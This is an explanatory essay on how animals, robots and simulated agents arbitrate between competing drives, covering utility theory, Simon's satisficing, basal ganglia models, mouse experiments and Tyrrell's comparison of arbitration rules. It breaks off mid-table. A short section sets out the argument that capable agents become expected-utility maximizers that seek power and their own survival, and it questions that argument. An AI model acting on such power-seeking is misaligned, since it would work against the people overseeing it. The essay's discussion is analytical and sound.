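# Competing drives instead of a single utility function: action selection in animals, robots and AI agents

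## The problem of choosing between drives, and why a single utility function is the usual answer

Action selection is the problem of choosing what to do next when several behaviours compete for one body. Every animal faces it, and so does any robot with more than one job. It also matters for AI agents, because a well-known argument for expecting capable AI to be dangerous assumes that a capable agent settles such conflicts as if it ranked every outcome on a single scale. Many agents that get by well do not seem to do this.

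A hungry and even thirstier animal has grass in one direction, a stream in another, a steep drop nearby and a predator that has just come into view. It must choose whether to graze, drink, back away from the edge or freeze. In *Defining the Action Selection Problem*, Tyrrell (1992) described a similar scene, with food, water, a hazard and a predator, and asked which action would be most appropriate. On Tyrrell's definition, actions are rivals when the body can carry out only one of them at a time.

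A drive is an internal signal that pushes an agent toward one kind of outcome. It usually grows with an unmet need, as hunger does, but not always, because the demands on an animal differ in kind. In Tyrrell's account, hunger returns every day and is rarely urgent. The need to escape a predator depends entirely on what the animal senses around it. It may not arise for days, but when it does, it overrides everything else. A cliff edge only rules actions out, since the animal can move in any direction except toward it.

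An arbitration rule turns these demands into a single action. One of the simplest, which Tyrrell calls the drive model and traces to the psychologist Clark Hull, computes a strength for each drive and then picks an action to satisfy the strongest. It works well much of the time, but it fails in Tyrrell's scene if the predator is removed. The best move is then toward a spot with middling food and water, clear of the hazard. Because avoiding the hazard is the most urgent need, the drive model instead sends the animal directly away from the hazard, and the animal forgoes the food and water. The rule chooses a drive before it looks at actions, so it doesn't consider an action that suits several drives moderately well.

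A rule for finding a compromise between drives has to weigh amounts of food, water and danger against each other. The obvious way to weigh such different things is to convert them to a common scale.

### One number for every outcome

A utility function puts competing drives on a common scale by assigning one number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For each option, an expected-utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It always takes the option with the highest total.

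Suppose that a safe drink is worth 10 to the animal, a safe meal of grass 6, and being killed by the predator −100. The predator has a 5 per cent chance of killing the animal at the stream and a 1 per cent chance on the grass. Drinking then scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, and grazing scores 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−100) = 4.94. The animal should therefore graze, even though it needs water more. If it grows thirstier, so that a safe drink is worth 11, drinking scores 5.45 and the animal should drink.

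Where would numbers like these come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and showed that preferences of a certain shape already contain the numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the four conditions, or axioms, which come to this in plain words:

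- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

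Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every utility in the example and adding 100 changes the scores from 4.5 and 4.94 to 109 and 109.88, but the animal still grazes.

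An animal with several competing drives might violate these conditions. If nothing in the animal sets a rate of exchange between thirst and fear, then for some pairs of options it may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, so completeness fails. If no amount of grass makes up for even the smallest chance of a predator, continuity fails. The theorem does not apply to such an animal, and it would take a further argument to show that violating the conditions leaves the animal worse off.

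### Simon's organism

Herbert Simon, who worked on decision-making in economics and psychology and then on early artificial intelligence, doubted that a creature needs a common currency for comparing its drives. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) he criticized "economic man", an imaginary chooser with ample knowledge, a stable scale of preferences and the skill to work out which action ranks highest on it. Real choosers have limits, and Simon pointed out that some of what we call the environment, such as how fast an organism can move or how much it can compute, may lie inside the organism itself. A year later, in "Rational choice and the structure of the environment", he described an organism with almost none of economic man's advantages and calculated how well it would do.

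The biologist Nigel Franks retells the model in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*. The organism lives on a network of paths. Food is rare and lies at random junctions, one meal at each. All the organism does is wander at random until it sees food, walk to the food and eat it, and rest for the remaining time if a meal yields more energy than the average search burns.

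Four quantities settle whether it survives from one meal to the next. Let *p* be the fraction of junctions with food, *d* the number of paths leading on from each junction, *v* the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and *H* the number of moves it can make on one meal before it starves. Each move brings d^v new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them holds food is (1 − p)^(d^v). Food at the edge of vision is still *v* moves away, so the organism has to spot some within H − v moves. It starves if every one of those moves reveals nothing, and the probability of that is

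(1 − p)^((H − v) · d^v).

In a numerical example, one junction in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead from each junction, and the organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves in which to find a meal. Each move reveals 1,000 new junctions and so has about a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing food. The probability of finding none in 100 moves is about one in 22,000 (Franks gives the rounder figure of one in 10,000). Increasing the search time by a third reduces that risk to below one in 100,000. Seeing four moves ahead instead of three reduces it to something like one in 10^40, because the range of sight enters the formula as an exponent of an exponent. A blind organism that eats only what it stumbles on would have about one chance in a hundred of surviving. The organism's safety therefore depends on its eyesight, its storage and the supply of food, and hardly at all on its skill in choosing,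 because it has very little choosing to do.

So far the organism has one need. Simon's scheme for several needs, which he restated in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), adds very little to the mechanism. Each drive rises with the hours of deprivation. Needs wait in a queue, so an animal that is drinking finishes before it looks for food. But each drive also has a threshold above which it becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the animal is doing. The animal can therefore choose between food and water without calculating how much one is worth relative to the other.

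The scheme works under two conditions. First, meeting all the needs must take, on average, only a small part of the time available. With the figures above, the organism spots food after ten or eleven moves on average and needs three more to reach it, which is about 14 of the 103 moves that one meal sustains. A need for water with the same figures would take another 14, leaving nearly three quarters of the moves free. Second, each drive must become active early enough, given how much the animal can store and how long a search may take, so much of the animal's intelligence lies in where its thresholds are set. If the organism rested until it had only 50 search moves left, its risk of starving would rise from one in 22,000 to about one in 150.

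Simon called this satisficing: the organism looks for a path that allows "satisfaction at some specified level of all its needs", rather than the best path. The behavioural ecologists David Stephens and John Krebs criticised the idea, and Franks concedes that in a long competitive struggle the efficient ought to replace the merely sufficient. But Franks replies that the environment still sets many of the limits on how rational any creature can be. Both points seem right to me, but the model's results support the critics more than Franks allows. Better foraging would do little for the survival of an organism that starves once in 22,000 meals, but a rival that spent the same free time raising more young would outbreed it. Simon's organism has no rivals. Franks places its world in the simplest of four classes of environment, one with a single player and food strewn at random, where there is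 nothing to learn.

### From competence to power

The critics' point about competition is a small version of a larger argument. According to that argument, capable agents avoid choices that defeat their own aims, and an agent that reliably does so acts as an expected-utility maximizer. Whatever such an agent values, it will usually find resources, power and its own survival useful, so it will seek them.

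Coherence arguments connect avoiding self-defeat to maximizing expected utility. In the usual example, which Levine gives, an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer than it began. This is called a money pump. Levine suggests that competition may therefore select, over time, for agents that are well modelled as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, also encourages maximization, because it scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. Levine cautions that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, and that exact maximization would take unlimited computing power, which no agent has.

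The final step, from maximizing to power-seeking, is the claim of instrumental convergence, which depends on separate premises about what kinds of goals agents have and what their environments allow.

An agent built from competing drives casts doubt on the middle step of this argument. Simon's organism makes no comparisons, yet it is hard to find a case where its choices are self-defeating. Perhaps a more demanding world would expose such choices, giving selection or training something to correct. Or the organism may already act as an expected-utility maximizer would, despite having no utility function inside it.

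### What an agent runs, and what describes it

That last possibility depends on distinguishing the procedure an agent uses to decide from whether a utility function fits its behavior. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns only the fit. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximizing expected utility, but it may choose its actions by calculation, by habit or by a queue of drives.

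Biologists routinely rely on this distinction. Tyrrell defines the most appropriate action as the one that maximizes the number of copies of the animal's genes in future generations. A theorist can use that single number to judge actions, but the animal does not compute it. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (2018) makes a related point about choosers in general. In its formal model, a simple procedure can produce the same choices as rational preferences would if the environment is rich enough, for instance because it lets the chooser sort and filter the options.

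The two questions come apart in the other direction as well, and Simon's only short story happens to contain both cases. "The Apple", which the blog Club Troppo reprinted in *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020), turns the model of 1956 into fiction. Hugo lives alone in a castle of endless rooms, a few of which contain a laid table. At first he eats whatever he finds when he is hungry. The search takes about three hours a day and leaves him ten for idling. An observer could easily write down a utility function for this Hugo, with food above no food when he is hungry and leisure above food when he is not, though Hugo himself calculates nothing. Then he develops tastes. He begins to keep a score-card, with 10 or 15 points for each favourite food, a bonus of 5 if he has not had it lately, and a heavy penalty when hunger forces him to settle for a dull meal. Now there really is a scoring procedure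 at work, and yet no fixed ranking of meals and rooms fits his choices over the months, because his tastes keep shifting: he comes to like green and blue rooms, which he had not much cared for, since they tend to lead to good food. (He also walks twenty or thirty miles a day, loses weight, and watches his scores fall. As evidence about real agents this is worth nothing, but it leaves little doubt about what Simon thought of maximizing.)

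A utility function can describe an agent that does not contain one, but what the agent does when its surroundings change depends on its mechanism. In Levine's example, "it keeps the room warm" is a good description of a thermostat wired to a heater. If the same device is wired to an air conditioner, it will chill the room, calling for more cooling the further the temperature drops. The description held only while the surroundings stayed the same. The mechanism therefore matters when predicting what a powerful AI agent would do with new opportunities, because those are changes in its surroundings.

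It may be impossible to tell from behaviour alone which description is correct. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. An animal that never goes down to the stream may value safety very highly, or it may just believe that the stream is dry.

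## How animal brains settle conflicts between needs

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so biologists have also asked what happens inside an animal that is hungry and thirsty at once. The first answers came from ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions and had to infer the mechanisms from that behaviour. Later answers are based on anatomy, recordings from hundreds of neurons at a time, and a small robot.

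### The ethologists' models

In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Niko Tinbergen modelled behaviour as a hierarchy of centres in the nervous system. Hormones, internal stimuli and the season act on the top centre, which is the reproductive centre in a male stickleback in spring. A block holds back each centre's activity until the animal meets a particular stimulus, and then the activity passes down a level. For the stickleback, suitable shallow water removes the block, and activity passes to the centres for fighting, nest-building, courtship and care of the young. A rival's red belly then triggers fighting, and the rival's next move determines whether the fish bites, chases or threatens. Centres on the same level inhibit one another, so the animal performs one act at a time.

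The hierarchy explains the order of an animal's acts well, but it has no rule for weighing hunger against thirst. David McFarland and Richard Sibly addressed this problem in "The behavioural final common path" (1975). In their model, every factor that affects behaviour, such as a shortage of water or the sight of food, is an axis of a space, and the animal's present condition is a point in that space. Each point determines the strength of the animal's tendency towards each behaviour. Suppose that the tendency to feed is hunger multiplied by the attractiveness of the food. An animal with a hunger of 8 that sees food with an attractiveness of 2 is then as ready to feed as one with a hunger of 4 that sees food with an attractiveness of 4. A curve through all the points with the same tendency to feed looks much like an economist's indifference curve.

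Incompatible behaviours have to share one path to the muscles, and the behaviour with the strongest tendency controls it. The strengths of the tendencies to feed, drink and flee must therefore be on a common scale. McFarland and Sibly left open what in the brain provides that scale.

### A brake on every behaviour

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that the comparison happens in the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures deep in the brain that receive signals from nearly the whole cortex and from many regions below it. One argument for this is that a central switch needs fewer connections. If each of *n* behaviours inhibits every other one directly, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten behaviours, and an eleventh adds 20 more. A central switch needs one connection from each behaviour and one back, so ten behaviours take 20 connections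 and an eleventh adds two.

The proposed switch releases behaviours that are commanded elsewhere in the brain. Many regions can issue these commands, which run directly to the motor centres, with side branches to the basal ganglia. The branches carry the action's salience, a measure of its urgency. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the overall firing of a population of neurons could represent salience. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire all the time and inhibit the motor centres, so at rest every behaviour is held back. When a strong signal for drinking reaches the striatum, the main input structure, neurons there silence the output neurons that were inhibiting drinking, and the command to drink gets through. A second input structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output neurons for all behaviours, which strengthens the inhibition of those that were not selected.

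Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*, turned the scheme into a working model in which salience is a single number for each action. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, give its equations. The brake *B* on any one action settles at

B = 0.2 + 0.9 × S − D − 0.3 × G,

and cannot fall below zero. Here *S* is the subthalamic activity summed over all the actions, *D* is the striatal activity for this action alone, and *G* is this action's activity in a third structure, the globus pallidus, which keeps the other two in balance. With five behaviours and no signals, every brake stands at about 0.17, which is enough to stop everything. Any strong signal raises *S* and so tightens all the brakes, and only an action with a large enough *D* of its own escapes.

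If the brain always released the action with the strongest signal, a few sips would leave a thirsty animal slightly hungrier than thirsty, a few bites would reverse that, and the animal would keep switching between drinking and eating. Ethologists call this dithering. In the model, releasing an action also releases a loop through the thalamus and cortex that adds to that action's salience, so a rival has to be clearly stronger to take over.

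Experiments on the output neurons fit the idea of a brake. When researchers used a drug to silence those neurons in rats, the animals could not stop themselves from turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, where possible, biting it. When the brake fails to lift, the animal hardly moves unless a stimulus is exceptionally strong. The circuit is also very old. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, found practically the same circuit in the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from those of other vertebrates about 560 million years ago. They suggest that as animals evolved new behaviours, they also evolved more copies of the circuit, with the same design. Simple decisions of this kind do not require a cortex, since cats without one still search for food and eat it.

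### The model in a robot

A model that picks the largest of several numbers on a computer might still fail in a physical body, where sensors are noisy and actions take time. Prescott and colleagues therefore used theirs to control a wheeled robot six centimetres across. They based the task on how a hungry rat behaves in an unfamiliar enclosure. The rat keeps to the walls at first and later ventures out to carry food to a corner. The robot had five behaviours: look for a wall, follow a wall, look for a cylinder (its "food"), pick one up, and put one down in a lit corner (its "nest"). It also had two drives: fear, which started high and faded with time, and hunger, which rose until the robot delivered a cylinder.

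The salience of each behaviour was a weighted sum of the drives and the robot's sensor readings. Looking for a cylinder gained 0.45 for every unit of hunger and lost 0.06 for every unit of fear. At the start of a trial, in the open with fear at 1 and hunger at 0.2, the weights give looking for a wall a salience of 0.41 and looking for a cylinder 0.27, so the robot headed for a wall. In one trial it found the wall after three seconds and followed it. By the same weights, looking for a cylinder became more salient than staying with the wall after about 30 seconds, but the feedback loop kept the robot at the wall until 52 seconds, when the saliences were roughly 0.5 for the cylinder and 0.4 for the wall.

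Over five trials of five minutes, the model made about 10,000 selections. In 84.4 per cent, it released one behaviour fully and the others not at all. In 9.7 per cent it released something only partly, and in 5.9 per cent it released nothing, mostly when both drives were low. It never fully released two behaviours at the same time. On about a tenth of all time-steps, the robot continued a behaviour although a rival had higher salience.

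The robot's actions formed sensible sequences: find a cylinder, grasp it, find a wall, follow the wall, put the cylinder down. These sequences arose because each act changed what the robot sensed next. Its designers had not built in a hierarchy like Tinbergen's, with foraging above and the separate acts below, though an observer might have inferred one. The result is evidence that a circuit like this can choose well when the saliences are sensible. It does not explain where sensible saliences come from, because the researchers chose the weights by hand and adjusted them until the robot behaved appropriately.

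The model does badly when two behaviours are urgent at once. In a simulation of 10,000 pairs of saliences, when both saliences were above about 0.6, the winning behaviour began to lose its full release and the losing one began to gain some. The researchers then added 0.4 to every salience in the robot and ran five two-minute trials. The robot slowed down, mixed one behaviour with another and completed no foraging sequences. It spent most of its time switching between looking for a cylinder and picking it up, about 14 times in each trial.

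The cause was in the grasping routine, which makes the robot back away from the cylinder to make room for its gripper. Its short-range sensors can then no longer detect the cylinder. Normally the routine stays selected because it adds to its own salience at this point. With all saliences high, the model also partly released the behavior of looking for a cylinder, which weakened the feedback that kept the grasping routine's clock running. The clock stopped, the extra salience disappeared, and the robot went back to looking for a cylinder, found the same one and began the routine again.

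Real animals in conflict behave similarly. The ethologist Robert Hinde listed several such behaviours, including starting an action without finishing it, alternating between two actions, and mixing the movements of both. He also listed displacement activity, such as grooming when the choice is between fighting and fleeing, which the robot did not show. In later runs with the same robot, Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, lowered the simulated level of dopamine, a chemical that controls how readily the striatum responds. The robot became slow and finally could not start moving, much like a patient with Parkinson's disease. Higher saliences partly restored its movement. With too much dopamine, the robot also performed fragments of actions that had lost the competition. How well this arbitration rule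 works therefore depends on the general level of excitation as well as on which need is greatest.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

Aristotle asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty, halfway between food and drink, would stay put. Later philosophers retold the problem with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied the same conflict between hunger and thirst in mice.

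Researchers kept 15 mice short of both food and water and ran 22 sessions. In each session, they held a mouse's head still at an equal distance from two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. They salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst. One odour meant that both were available, and the mouse received a drop of about five microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. Another odour meant that neither was available. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session, until they wanted no more of either.

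A mouse would take water many times in a row, then abruptly switch to food and stay with that. The distribution that the researchers fitted to these runs implies an average of about 16 choices per run. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Greater thirst made water more likely, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. This behaviour does not fit three simpler rules. Mice that served one need until it was satisfied would have switched once, mice that always served the greater need would have alternated regularly as soon as the two were level, and mice that chose at random would have taken food and water in no particular order.

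That comparison has a weakness. The researchers estimated thirst at any moment from how much water the mouse went on to drink before it stopped, and hunger from how much it went on to eat. Such a rough measure of need will predict choices poorly even if need controls them. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used light to turn on thirst-producing neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Under the same stimulation, a mouse sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes did not. When it switched, it tended to keep drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

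The researchers also recorded from 1,536 sites across the brain at once in seven mice. About a fifth of the neurons carried information about the coming choice in the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know whether a reward would be offered. The researchers could predict the choice with high accuracy from all the neurons together, but the prediction became unreliable just before a switch. So the mouse usually has a goal before it has an opportunity to pursue it, and the goal becomes unsettled shortly before it changes.

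Their explanation borrows an equation from physics for the jostling of a particle in a liquid. The state of the brain is like a ball on uneven ground with one hollow for food and another for water. At every moment its velocity is

(a × the downhill slope) + (b × random noise),

where *a* and *b* are constants. Hunger deepens one hollow and thirst the other, and eating or drinking makes the corresponding hollow shallower. Mostly the ball stays in the hollow it is in, but now and then the noise carries it over the ridge. With three constants fitted to the data, simulated mice had runs of about the right length and responded to added thirst only some of the time, as the real ones did. The model also implies that a mouse is more likely to switch the longer it has to wait between choices, even if its needs stay the same. The real mice showed this too, although the match was loose.

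Like the basal ganglia model, this account relies on persistence to prevent dithering. In the robot, however, the stronger salience wins, with an allowance for what the robot is already doing, whereas in the mice the needs only set the probability of pursuing each goal. The recordings showed information about the goal in many regions, with more in the hypothalamus and midbrain than in the cortex, and no single region appeared to control the changes in goal. Richman and colleagues sampled only a small fraction of the brain, though, and may have missed a region that does. Both accounts could be true if a goal that drifts at random supplies the saliences and the basal ganglia turn them into movement.

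A mouse in this experiment would have its fill of both food and water within the session, so the order made no difference to it. If it is nearly indifferent between the two spouts, it could switch between them at random and still be maximizing a utility function, even though its choices vary under the same conditions. Staying at one spout for a while would also do it no harm.

### Does the brain put everything on one scale?

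Many neuroscientists think that an animal comparing saliences is comparing values. In "The root of all value" (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain converts rewards of every kind into a common currency before it chooses. Much of the evidence comes from brain imaging. According to Sripada's *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low at the front of the brain, rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and many other rewards. This activity also predicts how people trade one kind of reward for another, a finding that *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* also describes for trades between money and food and between money and looking at faces. The behaviour of single neurons also fits this view. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*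 (2025), neurons in an overlapping region, the orbitofrontal cortex, respond to an odour that signals a certain juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) reply that the brain may make many choices without computing value. By value they mean a single number for each item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on the other options. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need such a number, because the two meet different needs and the person can choose based on whether they are thirsty or need to travel. When the goods are similar, a person can compare them one feature at a time until a feature decides the choice, or repeat an earlier choice.

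They also think the recordings show which option the animal prefers, rather than the value of each option in a common currency. In a well-known experiment on monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A value in a common currency would be the same in both cases, so these neurons seem to register the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. Some later studies found more stable responses, but the activity of most neurons in the region is unrelated to value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that larger rewards also attract more attention and arousal, so a study that uses only rewards cannot separate value from importance. Including punishments makes this possible, because a severe punishment is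 important but has low value.

Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have not resolved the dispute. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that electrical stimulation there can bias choices, but that damaging or inactivating the region has had conflicting effects. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports one experiment in which inactivating the medial part had no effect on such choices. Other regions also carry value signals, so a negative result in one region does not rule out a common scale in another.

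Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose that four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens whatever turns out better than expected may end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions, but its strengths don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third. Some human choices fit this picture. In one study, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When the experimenters later mixed the pairs, people tended to prefer the less punishing option to the less rewarding one, even though only the less rewarding one ever brought a reward. They had apparently learned which option to choose and which to avoid within each pair, but not values that they could use in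 new comparisons.

Sripada answers that a learner of this kind still uses a common scale while it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it chooses. It strengthens or weakens its actions according to the total reward that followed, and to compute that total it has to put food, safety and everything else into one number. This seems right for learners that work from a single total, but it concedes a good deal. One advantage Sripada claims for a common scale is that it lets an agent adjust easily when, say, a food stops doing it any good. An agent that keeps only the finished habits has no scale to consult, so it has to learn again from experience.

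Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value as an amount. If they do, they should respond to two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together as they do to one offer of 0.10 millilitres, even when the animal has never encountered the combination before. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this test.

### Is salience a utility under another name?

In their 2024 paper, Prescott and colleagues describe salience as a common currency, but they allow that the brain may also select actions without one. Salience resembles utility, perhaps closely enough for some purposes, because it reduces different things to numbers on one scale, and the action with the highest number is usually selected.

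The robot's saliences differed from utilities in two ways. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change an agent's choices, but adding 0.4 to every salience wrecked the robot's foraging. The robot's choices also depended on what it was already doing, so the same saliences could lead to different actions. Utilities could account for this second difference if "carry on drinking" and "switch to drinking" were counted as separate options. The first difference is harder to account for because it concerns the scale itself.

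Salience also belongs to a behaviour at a given moment, not to an outcome. The robot calculated it from its current drives and sensor readings, without predicting results. Evolution or learning may have set an animal's saliences so that the most salient behaviour is usually the one likely to turn out best. A utility function would then describe the animal, but perhaps only in familiar surroundings, as with the thermostat.

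Even if Levy and Glimcher are right that the brain computes a value for everything, its choices may still be inconsistent. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) calls a single scale mathematically necessary for consistent choice, but as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the scale need only describe the choices, and the brain doesn't have to compute it. Sripada distinguishes value, a quantity that brains represent and compare, from utility as economists define it, and uses the distinction to explain how people can choose by value and still change their preferences with irrelevant features of the situation. If the value a brain assigns to an option depends on the other options on offer, the brain may compute values for every choice and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

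## Arbitration rules built by hand for robots and simulated animals

An engineer who gives a robot several jobs has to write down its full arbitration rule, so the rule's faults are easier to trace than a brain's. Researchers studying animal behaviour had proposed such rules since the 1940s, and roboticists added their own from the mid-1980s. Most of these rules use fixed priorities, energy that spreads between behaviours, a hierarchy that picks one winner at each level, or a form of voting.

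### Fixed priorities

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought that a mobile robot needed one system for sensing, one for planning and one for carrying out the plan. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, which instead divides the work into layers that each handle a whole task. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it explore. The layers above these build maps and, higher up, make plans.

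Each layer continuously receives its own sensor data and computes its own commands. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's output and substitute its own. For example, when the exploring layer has a destination, its heading can replace the random one from the wandering layer. The motors carry out whatever command remains. The lower layers keep running, so the robot still wanders and avoids obstacles when the exploring layer produces no command.

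This rule is fast, and engineers can add a layer without rebuilding the others. But the wiring determines only which layer can override which, not how great a need must be before its layer should take over. If a layer that looks for a charger always overrides exploring, the robot will stop exploring even when its battery is nearly full. The designer can add a condition to prevent this, but a robot with a dozen needs would require many such conditions. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, concluded that subsumption is a way of building controllers rather than a rule for choosing actions, because it does not specify how to compare needs. Some simple animals seem to manage with fixed priorities. In the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, some behaviours dominate others in a fairly strict order that does not depend on how short of food the animal is.

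### Energy spreading between behaviours

In 1989, Pattie Maes proposed a network without layers. In Tyrrell's account, each behaviour, such as "drink" or "approach water", has three lists of conditions: those it requires, those it tends to bring about, and those it tends to undo. The network's inputs are true-or-false sensor readings for each condition and the current strengths of the animal's needs.

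Sensors send energy to the behaviours whose conditions are true, and needs send energy to the behaviours that would satisfy them. Behaviours then pass energy to each other. If there is no water within reach, "drink" passes energy back to "approach water", which would make drinking possible, and "approach water" passes energy forward to "drink". Behaviours also take energy from others that would undo their conditions. After each round, the network considers the behaviours whose conditions are all true and runs the one with the most energy, as long as that energy is above a threshold. If no behaviour qualifies, the threshold falls by a tenth and another round begins.

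A network like this can produce a sensible sequence of acts without a plan, but it has trouble when several needs compete. Suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty, has water at its feet and can see food some way off. It should drink first. But "eat" cannot run yet, so it exchanges energy with "approach food", and each raises the other's energy every round. "Drink" can already run, so it has no such exchange with "approach water". Tyrrell showed that in a case like this "approach food" overtakes "drink" within five rounds, whatever the network's settings. If no act has been selected by then, the animal walks away from the water.

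The network also miscounts needs. "Approach food" receives energy from three behaviours (eating cereal, eating fruit and catching prey), and adding these amounts counts the same hunger three times. "Explore" receives energy that originates in hunger, thirst and the urge to mate, which are separate reasons to explore, so these amounts should be added. The network doesn't record which need the energy came from, and Tyrrell found no formula that worked in both cases.

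### One winner at each level, or none until the end

In a winner-take-all hierarchy, such as Tinbergen's, there is competition at every level, first between whole systems such as feeding and escape. Only the winner at each level passes activation down. The drive model is a simple version with only one level of competition, between drives.

The top level's choice limits all the later ones, so it has to be well informed. Whether the animal should feed depends on its hunger and on whether food is nearby, so the top level needs most of the sensory detail that the lower levels use. Tyrrell calls this a sensory bottleneck. Once the top level has chosen another activity over feeding, the location of the food has no influence on what the animal does.

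The roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton removed the early contests in a 1989 design that Tyrrell calls a free-flow hierarchy. Every system stays active and gives positive or negative scores to the options below it, and these scores pass down to the individual actions. The agent chooses only at that level, taking the action with the highest combined score.

One of Tyrrell's examples shows the difference. An animal has a dangerous drop to the north and food to the west. Suppose that avoiding the drop has a strength of 0.9 and hunger a strength of 0.6, and that the two drives score the four possible moves like this:

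| Move | Avoiding the drop | Hunger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| West | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Under winner-take-all, the drive to avoid the drop wins, 0.9 to 0.6, so the animal moves south, the best move for that drive alone. Under free flow it moves west, which keeps it clear of the drop and brings it nearer to the food.

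Free flow has its own typical failure, caused by adding up the scores. In Tyrrell's first version, the animal moved constantly and never mated. Many drives give some reason to move in a particular direction, but usually only one gives a reason to eat or to mate, so moving always won. Adding also overstates the value of heading for several things at once. A step towards a mate, a pool and some shade is worth less than three separate steps, because a predator or another urgent need may interrupt the animal before it reaches all three.

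Tyrrell therefore replaced the sum with a compromise between the largest score and the sum. For the scores in favour of an action, it is

(largest score + *a* × sum of scores) / (1 + *a*),

and a matching formula handles the scores against. Suppose that five drives each give 0.2 to moving west and one drive gives 0.6 to eating. Plain addition prefers moving, by 1.0 to 0.6. With *a* at 0.25, eating wins by 0.6 to 0.36. Tyrrell also subtracted a penalty from actions that only prepare for a reward, because they take time and may come to nothing. The penalties needed care, since in one version they were so heavy that a starving animal ignored food it could plainly see. Tyrrell admits that the formula is "something of a fudge".

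### Thirteen problems and one animal

To compare these rules, Tyrrell wrote a simulation of a small male animal living on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and did so before reading most of the literature on arbitration rules, so as not to favour any of them. The animal lives for at most ten days of 500 steps each, and at every step it chooses one of 35 actions. It has thirteen problems to deal with:

- finding food, finding water, keeping its temperature within bounds and keeping clean;
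- escaping predators, watching for them and staying close to cover;
- avoiding dangerous places, other animals that might injure it and the edge of the world;
- keeping track of where it is, sleeping in its den at night and mating.

The animal sees at most a few squares ahead and often makes mistakes, sometimes seeing predators that are not there. Predators can still see at night, when the animal is blind. It also has too little time. Using an animal controlled by drives, Tyrrell estimated that dealing properly with every survival problem would take at least 109 per cent of its time, and that it did best when it spent another 14 per cent on mating.

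The measure of success was genetic fitness, which here means the number of times the animal mated before it died. Tyrrell tested the drive model, Maes's network, a winner-take-all hierarchy and the revised free-flow hierarchy, along with a model by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. In Lorenz's model, a need works like a tap running into a tank, and the pressure in the tank drives the behaviour. Each mechanism lived about 1,650 lives in each of four worlds: the standard one and three others with changes to the animal's perception, navigation or movement. These were the average numbers of matings per life:

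| Mechanism | Standard world | Perception changed | Navigation changed | Movement changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy (revised) | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
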